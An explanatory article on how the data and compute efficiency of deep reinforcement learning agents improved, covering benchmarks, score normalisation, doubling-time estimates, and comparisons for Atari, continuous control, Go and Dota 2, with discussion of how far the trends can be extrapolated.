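# Trends in the Data and Compute Efficiency of Deep Reinforcement Learning, and Whether They Can Be Extrapolated a Year Ahead

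## What data efficiency and compute efficiency mean, and how they are measured

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to make decisions by trial and error. The method is best known for programs that play Go and video games, but engineers have also applied it to robots and to the control of fusion plasma. Learning this way takes a lot of practice. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* that some of the best Atari-playing programs at the time needed tens or hundreds of millions of time steps, equivalent to several weeks of play, for games that people learn in minutes.

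The amount of experience and calculation that deep reinforcement learning programs need has fallen fast since 2015. If the trend is stable, one can use it to estimate what programs will need a year from now. This requires measuring both data efficiency and compute efficiency. Data efficiency, also called sample efficiency, concerns how much experience a program needs, and compute efficiency concerns how much calculation it needs.

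### Agents, rewards and replay

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting on an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns the next observation and a number called the reward. In an Atari game, the observation is the screen image and the reward is the change in score. The agent isn't told which action is right. Training adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count less, with a reward k steps ahead weighted by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. "Deep" refers to the many-layered neural network that represents the policy or the agent's estimates of future reward.

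Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, from which many later Atari agents descend. The network takes in the last four screen images and outputs one number per possible action. This number, the Q-value, estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards. Training repeats a short loop:

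1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. With some small probability it takes a random one instead, so that it keeps exploring.
2. It stores the transition (situation s, action a, reward r, next situation s′) in a replay buffer, a memory of roughly the last million transitions.
3. It draws 32 stored transitions at random and computes a target for each: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action a′, by the network's own estimates.
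4. It adjusts the network's weights so that Q(s, a) moves a little towards the target.

Step 3 allows one transition to be used in many updates. The random draw also breaks up runs of nearly identical images, from which a network learns poorly. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that switching replay off severely reduced DQN's performance.

Old transitions stay usable because the target does not depend on which policy collected them. A transition records what happened after an action in a given situation, and that record remains valid whoever chose the action. Only the maximum over next actions depends on a policy, and the network recomputes it from its current weights. An algorithm that can learn from the actions of another policy, including its own earlier versions, is called off-policy.

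On-policy algorithms lack this freedom. A policy-gradient method, for example, averages over the policy's own behavior to estimate how a small change in its action probabilities would change the reward it collects. Once the weights change, the stored games come from the old policy, so a second update requires new experience, as *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics* (2019) explains. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a very widely used on-policy algorithm, relaxes this limit somewhat by making several passes over each new batch. It then discards all or nearly all of the batch, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names as PPO's major weakness.

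The survey *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains* (2018) describes off-policy methods, which reuse data, as more sample-efficient but also more biased and more likely to diverge. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced a popular off-policy algorithm, also acknowledges that on-policy training tends to be more stable.

*Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) defines the replay ratio as the number of training updates per environment step. The 2015 version of DQN made one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. Each update used 32 transitions, so an average transition was used about eight times. At first, simply raising the ratio did not work well. Fedus and colleagues gave Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN, a ratio of 2.5 while holding the number of updates fixed, so it saw a tenth of the usual experience. Its scores fell by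 a median of 57 percent across 14 games.

Later agents can reuse experience far more. The BBF agent in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, runs at a replay ratio of 8, and they credit periodic resets of the network's weights with making such values possible. By 2025, ratios of 4 or more were common among top agents, according to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025). A high replay ratio saves experience but uses more compute, because every extra update requires computation.

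### Efficiency at a fixed score

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines an algorithm's sample efficiency on a given task as 1/S, where S is the number of samples (steps of experience) it needs to reach a given score. Compute efficiency has the same form, with floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in place of samples. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, argued for this measure by analogy with older parts of computer science, where researchers compare how much computation different algorithms need to solve the same problem, such as sorting a list.

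Many papers do the reverse. They fix the budget, say 100,000 steps, and compare the scores at the end. This can establish which algorithm is better at that budget, but it does not give the factor by which one needs less data than the other. Take two invented learning curves on one task, with human play at 1:

| Environment steps | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
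| Old algorithm | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.20 |
| New algorithm | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 1.50 |

After 100,000 steps, the new algorithm's score is 2.7 times the old one's, but this does not mean it needs 2.7 times fewer samples. The reduction in samples depends on the target score. The factor is 2 for a score of 0.40, which the old algorithm reaches in 100,000 steps and the new one in 50,000, and it is 4 for a score of 1.08. No factor can be calculated for a score of 1.35, because the old algorithm never reaches it. The ratio of scores also depends on the number of training steps, and by 800,000 steps it has shrunk to 1.25.

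Real results show the same gap. After 100,000 steps on 26 Atari games, BBF scores 1.045 and its predecessor SR-SPR scores 0.631, a ratio of 1.7. But Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF needs about 5 times fewer samples to reach human level. The shape of the learning curve also varies between games. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), extending one agent's training from 10 million frames to 200 million raised its score eightfold in Asterix and by one percent in Bowling.

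Dorner fixes the score mainly because the result is easier to interpret. The same gain in points may be trivial at one level of play and very hard at another, and it is unclear whether twice the score is twice as good in any meaningful sense. But an algorithm that needs twice as many samples to reach the same score is plainly half as efficient. Hernandez and Brown make a similar point about image recognition, where a rise from 94.99 to 99.99 percent accuracy is much more impressive than one from 89 to 94.

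Some papers compare agents at a fixed score. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) showed that their agent, Rainbow, matched DQN's best median score after 7 million frames. DQN's standard run is 200 million frames long, so the gain in data efficiency is at most a factor of 29, and less if DQN peaked before the end. Kaiser and colleagues made a similar comparison for SimPLe, an agent that practises inside a network trained to predict what the game will do next, called a world model. On more than half of their games, Rainbow needed at least twice as many samples as SimPLe to reach the same score.

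This method also has a weakness, because its result depends on which score researchers choose as the threshold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) points out that an easy threshold makes algorithmic improvement look small, because early models can reach it with a modest amount of extra compute. Any efficiency figure therefore needs to be reported with its threshold.

Measured gains in compute efficiency also depend on whether compute is counted in operations or dollars. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition fell tenfold over about four years. In a public competition with the same target, the dollar cost fell 184-fold in under a year. Dollar costs also reflect newer chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of the hardware, so counting operations better isolates improvements in the algorithm.

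Schwarzer and colleagues compare agents by hours on a graphics processor (GPU), a rougher but still informative unit. A BBF run takes 10 hours on half of an A100, an Nvidia chip, or about 5 GPU-hours. IRIS, an agent that learns inside a world model, takes a week on half of an A100, or about 84 GPU-hours. Both agents get 100,000 steps of experience per game.

### The benchmarks and their units

The Arcade Learning Environment, which lets programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games, supplies the most common tests. The games run at 60 frames (screen images) per second. Agents normally do not decide on every frame. They hold each action for several frames, a practice called frame skipping, and Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, give four and five as the common values. With a skip of four, one step lasts about a fifteenth of a second, as *Gotta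 Learn Fast* (2018), a benchmark based on the Sonic games, works out. The conversion is then

frames = 4 × steps.

Some papers count every frame and others count only the agent's decisions, so confusing the two units causes an error of a factor of four. Machado and colleagues recommend including skipped frames in the count, because the algorithm's designer chooses how many frames to skip.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget per task | Score |
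|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, full suite | 57 games (sometimes 55) | 200 million frames = 50 million steps, about 39 days of play | human-normalized |
| Atari 100k | 26 of those games | 100,000 steps = 400,000 frames, 111 minutes of play | human-normalized |
| MuJoCo tasks | simulated bodies, e.g. HalfCheetah | varies | raw reward |
| DeepMind Control | often six tasks, from images | 100,000 or 500,000 steps | 0 to 1,000 |

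The full suite thus allows 500 times as much experience per game as Atari 100k. (Dorner's paper gives the length of the longer run as 38.6 hours, but it should say days.) Kaiser and colleagues introduced the 100,000-step budget in 2019, and it roughly equals the two hours of practice that the human tester had before the scored games. The 26 games in Atari 100k are easier than the rest of the 55-game suite. Schwarzer and colleagues ran BBF on the other 29 games and found them significantly harder for BBF, and even more so for older agents.

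Atari results also differ in whether randomness was added to the games. The original console had no source of randomness, so an agent could in principle score well by memorizing a sequence of moves. To address this, Machado and colleagues proposed "sticky actions", in which the game repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one with some probability, usually 25 percent. Many results on the full suite use sticky actions, but Atari 100k does not. Adding them made little difference for BBF, but they may affect other agents more.

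MuJoCo is a physics simulator, and its tasks require continuous control, where the agent sets forces at joints instead of pressing buttons. In HalfCheetah, the agent makes a two-legged body run, usually reading positions and speeds directly from the simulator. In the DeepMind Control tasks that Dorner studied, agents must learn from images, which is harder. Neither set of tasks has a human reference score, so comparisons at a fixed score use a raw score as the threshold. Dorner used 2,000 for HalfCheetah and 400 for Walker Walk, a DeepMind Control task.

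All of these are simulations, where experience costs almost nothing. Dorner cites a system that reached a billion frames for 25 dollars. A physical robot cannot run faster than real time, so 50 million decisions at fifteen per second would take it the same 39 days of nonstop operation. Robots are also often fragile and expensive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists drones and wireless networks as other settings where data are expensive to collect. Dorner argues that progress on games may not carry over to such uses unless it improves sample efficiency, the accuracy of simulators, or the transfer of skills from simulation to the real world.

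### From many scores to one number

Points in one game do not compare with points in another, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalized score is

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score),

which puts random play at 0 and the professional games tester at 1, or 100 percent. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points, the tester 30.5 and BBF 370.6. BBF's normalized score is (370.6 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 368.9 / 28.8 = 12.8, or 1,280 percent. In Private Eye the same agent earns 40.5 points against 24.9 for random play and 69,571 for the tester, which comes to 0.0002. "Human level" in this literature means parity with that one tester on some average over games. It does not mean parity with the best players, or on every game.

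Schwarzer and colleagues collected figures for Atari 100k that show the choice of average matters a good deal. The table includes EfficientZero, a 2021 agent that plans with a learned model.

| Agent | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 1.046 | 0.289 | 0.501 |
| SR-SPR | 1.272 | 0.685 | 0.631 |
| EfficientZero | 1.945 | 1.116 | 1.020 |
| BBF | 2.247 | 0.917 | 1.045 |

IRIS's mean score is above human level, but its median is less than a third of human level. A few games with very high scores can account for much of a mean. Breakout alone contributes more than a fifth of BBF's. The median, which is the score of the middle game, is instead too insensitive to the other scores. An agent could score zero on nearly half of the games without changing its median.

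Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean (IQM) as a compromise. The IQM is the average of the scores that remain after pooling all training runs on all games and dropping the lowest and highest quarters. With 26 games and 100 runs of each, that leaves 1,300 of 2,600 scores. The IQM also varies less than the median from one set of runs to the next. This matters because a dependable median takes 50 to 100 runs, and most Atari 100k papers have used only three or five. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) also uses the IQM as its main measure, for much the same reasons.

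The measures can also rank algorithms differently. EfficientZero beats BBF on the median but loses on the mean and, narrowly, on the IQM. A record, meaning the best published result on a benchmark at a given date, therefore depends on which average is used. Older Atari papers mostly report the median and newer ones the IQM, so a series of results that spans both needs scores recomputed with the same average.

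### Doubling time

To compare gains over different periods, researchers convert them into a doubling time, the number of months in which efficiency doubles if it grows exponentially:

T = t / log₂(gain),

where t is the time elapsed and log₂(gain) is the number of doublings in it. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the Go program AlphaZero matched its predecessor AlphaGo Zero with an eighth of the computation, about a year later. Eightfold is three doublings, so T = 12 / 3 = 4 months. Turned round, the formula gives the gain to expect over a coming year, 2^(12/T), provided that the trend holds.

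Two data points give the same doubling time whether the gain between them came in small steps or in a single jump in the last month. Establishing a trend requires a longer series of results, with a curve fitted through the records. Dorner's doubling times, estimated this way, range from about 4 to 24 months, depending on the task and the chosen score. Over one year, a 4-month doubling time gives an eightfold gain, while a 24-month doubling time gives a 1.4-fold gain.

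## Trends fitted to published learning curves, 2015 to 2020

Papers that introduce a new agent often state how much less data it needs than one or two older agents. In 2021, Dorner combined such comparisons into a series that runs from 2015 to August 2020. Dorner used learning curves that other researchers had published instead of training agents, because results in deep reinforcement learning are difficult and costly to reproduce. For each curve, Dorner measured the number of samples at which it first reached a fixed score.

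### From learning curves to a doubling time

On the 57 Atari games, the fixed scores are the median human-normalized scores of DQN and three later agents, Double DQN, Dueling DQN and C51. In continuous control, they are raw scores. Dorner set two for each of five MuJoCo bodies, which agents control using positions and speeds (state-based control), and three for each of four DeepMind Control tasks, which agents learn from images (pixel-based control).

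Dorner searched the papers that cite each benchmark, then the papers they drew comparisons with, and continued until no new ones appeared. Thirteen algorithms had a usable learning curve on Atari. Seven of those curves come from one paper, in which Hessel and colleagues tested Rainbow and older agents under the same procedure.

Each publication then adds one point to the series, the record sample count as of its date. A paper that beats the record adds its own sample count, and a paper that falls short adds the current record-holder's. The last step is to fit an exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, to the series.

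Suppose four papers appear ten months apart and need 200, 100, 150 and 50 million frames. The third sets no record, so the series of records is 200, 100, 100 and 50. The best-fitting line through the logarithms of these values gives a doubling time of 17 months, while the first and last papers alone would give 15.

Repeating the old record in this way gives weight to periods without progress and makes the fit less sensitive to a single extreme result. But it also makes the doubling time depend on when the unsuccessful papers appeared. Dorner also tried two other fitting rules, which usually changed the result less than the choice of task and score did.

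### Doubling times on Atari and in continuous control

| Tasks | Task and score combinations | Doubling time | Average | Gain in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, median of 57 games | 4 | 10 to 18 months | 13 months | 1.6- to 2.3-fold |
| State-based control | 10 | 5 to 24 months | 11 months | 1.4- to 5.7-fold |
| Pixel-based control | 12 | 4 to 9 months | 5 months | 2.5- to 9.5-fold |

The last column is 2^(12/T), where T is the unrounded doubling time in months. Every fitted trend in the three groups is faster than Moore's law, usually taken as a doubling every two years, except for one combination that equals it.

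That combination is a score of 1,000 on Hopper, a task with a one-legged body, where the doubling time is 24 months. At a score of 3,000, the doubling time is 8 months. A forecast of next year's gain on Hopper would therefore be 1.4-fold or 2.8-fold, depending on the score chosen.

Raising the score threshold does not consistently lengthen or shorten the doubling time. On all five state-based tasks, the higher threshold has the shorter doubling time, but on Atari, the highest of the four thresholds has the longest doubling time. In Cheetah Run, a pixel-based task, the doubling time rises from 3.7 months at a score of 400 to 9.2 months at 800. A single doubling time for all of deep reinforcement learning would hide most of this variation.

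The pixel-based fits also cover the shortest period, about two and a half years, because the DeepMind Control Suite appeared only in 2018. Dorner considers them less robust than the others.

### More frames and higher scores

Algorithms came to need fewer samples to reach a given score, but the most ambitious Atari projects used far more samples. DQN trained on 200 million frames per game in 2015. By 2020 the largest project used 90 billion, 450 times as many, or a doubling every seven months. Ninety billion frames is 47.6 years of play per game at the console's normal speed.

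Fast simulators and parallel hardware made this practical. DQN took 9.5 days to train, whereas MuZero, a 2019 agent that plans with a learned model, trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours.

The 90 billion frames were used to train Agent57. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reported that the agent was the first to outscore the human tester on all 57 games. It passed the tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames. The other six took much longer, and Skiing, which gives a reward only at the end of a run, took 78 billion. The last and largest part of the growth in frames therefore went to a few hard games that barely affect the median.

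*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) criticized the growth in training frames as an obstacle to real-world use and argued that researchers should aim for top results within 200 million frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) matched Agent57's feat of beating the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, using 390 million frames.

Dorner used the growth in frames to estimate how much of the progress in top scores came from extra experience. The best median score doubled about every 12 months when any number of frames was allowed, and about every 23 months among agents limited to 200 million frames. Since progress was roughly twice as fast without the limit, Dorner attributes about half of it to more samples and half to better algorithms and more computation.

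This estimate is rough. Both trend lines are fitted to few records, and they track doublings of the score, a unit that Dorner elsewhere calls hard to interpret. The two halves are also not independent, because part of the half credited to samples depended on new algorithms. The extra experience helped agents that were designed to use it, but DQN's learning curve leaves it unclear whether billions of extra frames would have helped DQN at all.

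### The standstill of 2016 and the record of 2018

The records behind the smooth fitted exponentials improved unevenly. Dorner found only marginal improvements for more than a year and a half, between Dueling DQN at the end of 2015 and C51 in July 2017.

C51 introduced distributional methods, which estimate how likely each of many possible amounts of future reward is for an action, where earlier agents estimated only the average. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reported that after 50 million frames, C51 outperformed a fully trained DQN on 45 of 57 games. Several improvements followed within a year, including Rainbow, which combined the idea with five others. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) then presented IQN, which needed 100 million frames to match its closest predecessor's performance after 200 million.

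Dorner suggests that researchers had used up the easy improvements by the end of 2015 and that C51 made new ones possible. But the standstill may partly reflect which papers the series includes. *Learning to Play in a Day* (He, Liu and colleagues, November 2016) presented a variant of DQN that uses longer stretches of stored play. The rewards that followed an action set a lower bound on its Q-value, and rewards from earlier steps help set an upper bound. The Q-values of the actions that led to a reward therefore reflect it sooner.

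After training on 10 million frames, the agent outperformed competing methods on 30 of 49 games, although DQN had trained on 200 million. The paper is not among Dorner's Atari entries, which cover the 57-game suite. Beating an agent on most games does not guarantee a higher median score, so the result cannot be placed exactly in the series. If the agent did match DQN's median, it needed almost as few frames as Rainbow's 7 million, eleven months before Rainbow and in the middle of the supposed standstill.

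Progress in sample efficiency on Atari paused for a second time in 2018. Dorner found that no result on the full suite had beaten that year's record by August 2020. By then, researchers had largely turned to other goals. Some trained agents on billions of frames in parallel, some worked on the hardest games, and others competed on very small data budgets such as Atari 100k.

Missing data may exaggerate this pause too. MuZero reached a median of 731 percent with 200 million frames in 2019, about three times Rainbow's 230 percent, but Dorner could not obtain MuZero's learning curve. The final score alone does not show how soon MuZero reached lower scores, because an agent can start slowly and finish strongly. LASER, another agent from 2019, improved so steadily over its 200 million frames that it reached the lower scores no sooner than its predecessors.

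*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) still described Rainbow as a state-of-the-art method for sample efficiency on Atari. MuZero's result makes that description doubtful, but the description suggests that few researchers were tracking the sample-efficiency record.

Pauses between improvements have a large effect on the estimated doubling time. Rainbow appeared 32 months after DQN and needed up to 29 times fewer frames to match it, a doubling time of 6.6 months. If there were no further gain until August 2020, the same improvement would be spread over 66 months, and the doubling time would be 13.6 months. A forecast based on these two agents would have predicted a 3.5-fold gain over the following year if made in late 2017, and a 1.8-fold gain if made in 2020.

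### Where the gains came from

Off-policy algorithms set almost all the records in all three groups of tasks. Dorner singles out two improvements to these algorithms. The first corrects a bias in DQN's training target. Because the estimated Q-values contain errors, the highest tends to be too high, and a second network reduces this bias by providing a separate estimate. The second improvement is better exploration, for example by adding adjustable noise to the network's weights or by rewarding the agent for keeping its choices varied.

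World models contributed most in continuous control. Their main weakness is that prediction errors build up the further ahead they simulate. One remedy is to simulate only short sequences that start from real states in the replay buffer. Another is to penalize simulated sequences that stray too far from the training data.

Auxiliary objectives helped agents learn from images. An agent that sees only images must work out where its limbs are before it can learn to control them, and learning this from rewards alone is slow. Researchers therefore also trained the network on other tasks, such as reconstructing the image from a compressed version or producing similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image.

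Agents that learn from images had much room to improve. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) lists scores for Soft Actor-Critic on Walker Walk, a task in which a two-legged body learns to walk. After 100,000 steps, the algorithm scores 891 when it learns from positions and speeds and 28 when it learns from images. Some of the rapid progress in learning control from images probably came from closing this gap, and such progress would slow as the gap narrowed.

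The last contributor is tuning, the choice of settings such as the replay ratio. Dorner cites re-runs in which new settings alone made Rainbow more than ten times as sample-efficient at small budgets. Many recent papers on pixel-based control also aimed explicitly at sample efficiency, which may help explain the short doubling times there.

Several of these methods need fewer samples because they use more computation on each one. Dorner judges that this added computation usually grew more slowly than the computation used in the largest AI training runs, which doubled every 3.4 months according to OpenAI's compute study. But the fits do not measure computation, so they cannot establish a trend in compute efficiency.

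### Noise, tuning and the choice of tasks

The first limitation Dorner lists is noise in the learning curves. Scores fluctuate during training, so a curve may cross the threshold early by luck. The Atari curves also average very few training runs. The IQN paper lists one run each for DQN and C51, two for Rainbow and five for IQN. Hessel and colleagues evaluated their agents once every million steps, so Rainbow's crossing at 7 million frames comes after at most seven evaluations.

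Papers also differ in how they evaluate agents, as Machado and colleagues documented for Atari. Agarwal and colleagues found discrepancies in published comparisons on Atari and DeepMind Control. Tracking only the best result so far makes the problem worse, because it keeps lucky runs and drops unlucky ones from the series. One lucky run can then hold the record for years. Dorner suspects this happened at the C51 level on Atari, where the record changed only once in three years.

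At a doubling time of 11 months, efficiency doubles about five and a half times in five years. If such errors made the final record wrong by a factor of two, the true doubling time would be about 9 or 13 months, and the yearly gain would be about 2.5-fold or 1.9-fold instead of 2.1-fold. Errors of this size could not produce the whole trend, but they would make a one-year forecast noticeably less certain.

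The lack of retuning is a more serious problem. In most of the older papers, researchers were aiming for a high final score and had little reason to choose settings that save samples. If later researchers cared more about samples, some of the measured progress comes from that change of goal. Dorner replies that the early agents would then need many more samples than the fitted trend implies, and that they mostly do not.

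This is only partly reassuring, because a gradual change of goal would steepen the line while leaving the early agents on it. The tenfold gain from retuning Rainbow equals 3.3 doublings, or three years of progress at the 11-month rate. Published records are not enough to separate such gains from those of new methods. That requires rerunning old and new algorithms with equal tuning, which Dorner recommends for future work.

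Progress is probably slower on tasks outside Dorner's sample. Dorner picked popular benchmarks of moderate difficulty because these have the most published results, and researchers tend to stay with benchmarks on which they are making progress. Even within Atari, gains vary widely between games. Kapturowski and colleagues' agent needed 9 times fewer frames than Agent57 to reach human level in Road Runner and 721 times fewer in Skiing. Dorner could not fit any trend for robotics benchmarks because they had too few published results.

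Finally, the sample counts cover only the last training run, not the samples researchers use to try out settings and designs, which they seldom report. For OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, a new run with the finished design took less than a third as long as the original training. Developing a new agent can therefore take several times as many samples as the published count. This affects the doubling time only if the share of samples used for development changed over the years, and the published papers do not contain enough information to check that.

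### Walker Walk and the single-sample prediction

Dorner also argues against extending the trends too far. If the trend for a score of 400 on Walker Walk continued, an agent would reach that score after a single sample within six and a half years. Counted from August 2020, when the data end, that is by early 2027.

The calculation is simple. If the record is S samples and the doubling time is T months, the trend reaches one sample after

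T × log₂(S) months.

The fitted doubling time for this task and score is 4.5 months. Going from 100,000 samples to one takes 16.6 halvings, or about 75 months. Starting from somewhat more samples would take six and a half years.

A sample is one step, and an episode of Walker Walk lasts 1,000 steps. After one step, an untrained agent has tried one action and received one reward, which is far too little to learn to walk. Some of the best agents in Dorner's data collect thousands of steps before they start training their policy. An agent that already had the right knowledge might walk at the first attempt, but the trend concerns agents trained from scratch.

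The trend implied that by March 2026, agents would need only about five steps to score 400 on Walker Walk when learning from images. That month, *ResWM* (2026) compared agents on this task after 100,000 steps. The best scored 772, while RAD, a 2020 agent that is also in Dorner's data, scored 552. Both agents pass 400 before 100,000 steps, so these scores don't give the exact reduction in samples. But the reduction is far smaller than the roughly 30,000-fold one that the trend predicts from August 2020 to March 2026.

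*Mind Dreamer* (2026) also compares agents, but with a higher target, 75 percent of the best score of DreamerV3, a leading world-model agent. The fastest agent needed about 125,000 steps to reach it, and DreamerV3 needed 187,000, only 1.5 times as many.

Pixel-based control has still improved. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reported a mean score 45 percent above DreamerV3's across image-based tasks with at most 200,000 steps each. On Walker Walk, however, the exponential trend stopped holding while agents still needed tens of thousands of steps, far above the minimum of one.

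The Atari trend is much further from this single-sample limit. If efficiency kept doubling every 11 months, going from Rainbow's 7 million frames in 2017 to a single frame would take about 21 years. The limit is therefore little help in predicting whether the Atari trend can continue for another year.

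## What it cost to repeat an earlier result: Go, Dota 2 and Atari

Dorner's trends measure sample efficiency, not compute efficiency. A more direct measure of compute efficiency is how much computation a later system needed to match an earlier result. Researchers have measured this for Go and Dota 2, and have made similar comparisons for Atari in frames and hours. The gains are as large as 200-fold, and some came within months. At face value, most of them imply much faster progress than Dorner's doubling times of 4 to 24 months.

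### Image recognition as a benchmark

Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, made their most careful comparison outside reinforcement learning, on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. They trained more than a dozen later networks, mostly from open-source code and with little tuning. For each network, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images it processed before it matched AlexNet's accuracy.

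By 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown estimated that efficiency doubled every 16 months. A harder target gave a doubling time of 17 months, so the choice of threshold made little difference here.

The measurement was still sensitive to details. AlexNet reached nearly all of its final accuracy after 62 of 90 passes through the data, and counting only those passes would reduce the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the size of the weight adjustments shrinks during training, from sudden drops to a smooth decline. This change alone often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4. Such errors have a limited effect on the trend over seven years, since a 30-fold gain still means a doubling about every 17 months, but over a few months an error of the same size could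 account for most of the result.

### Go: AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and KataGo

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to explore possible continuations. Training adjusts the network to predict the move the search rated best and the winner of the game. AlphaZero is a more general version that also learns chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

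Hernandez and Brown did not rerun either program. Their eightfold gain combines two published figures. AlphaZero's full training run took an estimated 4.4 times fewer operations than AlphaGo Zero's, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 updates:

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8.

The 4.4 comes from *AI and compute* (2018), an OpenAI analysis whose estimates are meant to be correct only within a factor of 2 to 3. If the estimates for the two programs were each wrong by a factor of 2, in opposite directions, the true gain could be as low as 2 or as high as 32. Over one year, a gain of 2 means a doubling time of 12 months, and a gain of 32 means 2.4 months.

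The elapsed time is just as uncertain. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero less than two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) published the full evaluation in December 2018. Hernandez and Brown count to the later date, but *AI and compute* appeared in May 2018, so its estimate presumably describes the 2017 version. Counting to the 2017 paper would give a doubling time of about 16 days instead of 4 months.

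Both versions made 700,000 updates and used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games, but training for Go took 34 hours in the 2017 version and 13 days in the 2018 version. If the chips were equally busy, the later version used about nine times as much computation, which would roughly cancel the eightfold saving. The 4-month doubling time therefore seems to combine the computation used by the 2017 version with the date of the 2018 one.

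AlphaGo Zero also had two versions, one trained for 3 days and one for 40. AlphaZero played against the 3-day version and won 61 percent of the games in the 2018 evaluation. Hernandez and Brown do not specify which version's compute they used. If they used the 40-day version's, the efficiency gain they report is too high.

AlphaZero's designers aimed for generality rather than efficiency. They even gave up rotating and reflecting the board, which works well in Go and turns one training position into eight.

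KataGo was designed to learn Go with less compute. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. ELF trained on 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs for a total of about 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 1.4 GPU-years, a saving of about 50-fold. Both used V100s, so faster hardware cannot explain the gain. The saving over Leela Zero, a volunteer project, was only about 10-fold, so the size of the gain depends on which program KataGo is compared with.

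Two of KataGo's methods helped reduce the computation it needed. Each finished game gives the network only one result to learn from, so it needs many games to learn to judge positions, but it needs deep searches to learn to choose moves. KataGo therefore searches deeply on a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, which lets it complete more games with the same computation. It also learns to predict who will own each point on the board at the end of the game, so if it misjudges one corner, the error shows up in that corner as well as in the final result.

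Wu tested six groups of improvements by removing them one at a time in runs of about two days. Without a given group, training took between 1.25 and 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. The six factors multiply to 9.1, including a factor of 2.6 from the two groups specific to Go. This leaves a factor of about 5.5 of the 50-fold difference unexplained. Wu suspects that some of the methods help more in longer runs, and attributes part of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation.

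KataGo's later developers made it stronger by using far more computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the latest networks had taken over 15,000 GPU-days to train, compared with 513 for the run that beat ELF. It also describes KataGo's efficiency gain as "several orders of magnitude", although a 50-fold gain is less than two orders of magnitude.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), published seven years after Wu's KataGo paper, calls KataGo the closest practical precedent for its work on efficient training. It also cautions that KataGo's methods may not save as much in other games. Completing more games is valuable in Go, where games are long, but in chess the same computation may be better used in another way.

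### Dota 2: OpenAI Five and Rerun

OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that its training took 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Training lasted ten months, during which the team kept changing the game version, the code and the network. They used a process they call surgery to transfer the trained agent to the new design after each change, instead of starting again.

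To find out how much time surgery had saved, OpenAI then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth as much as OpenAI Five, and won over 98 percent of its games against it. Rerun passed OpenAI Five's level before training stopped, so reaching that level took somewhat less than a fifth of the compute.

Rerun used the same learning algorithm as the first agent, PPO, and needed less compute because the team already knew which design to use. Berner and colleagues state that they could not have trained Rerun without the lessons of the first run. A team starting from nothing would have needed both runs, which together used 920 petaflop/s-days. The first run also used extra compute because the game changed about every two weeks during training. Surgery also held back the first agent, which stopped improving at a lower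 level than Rerun reached.

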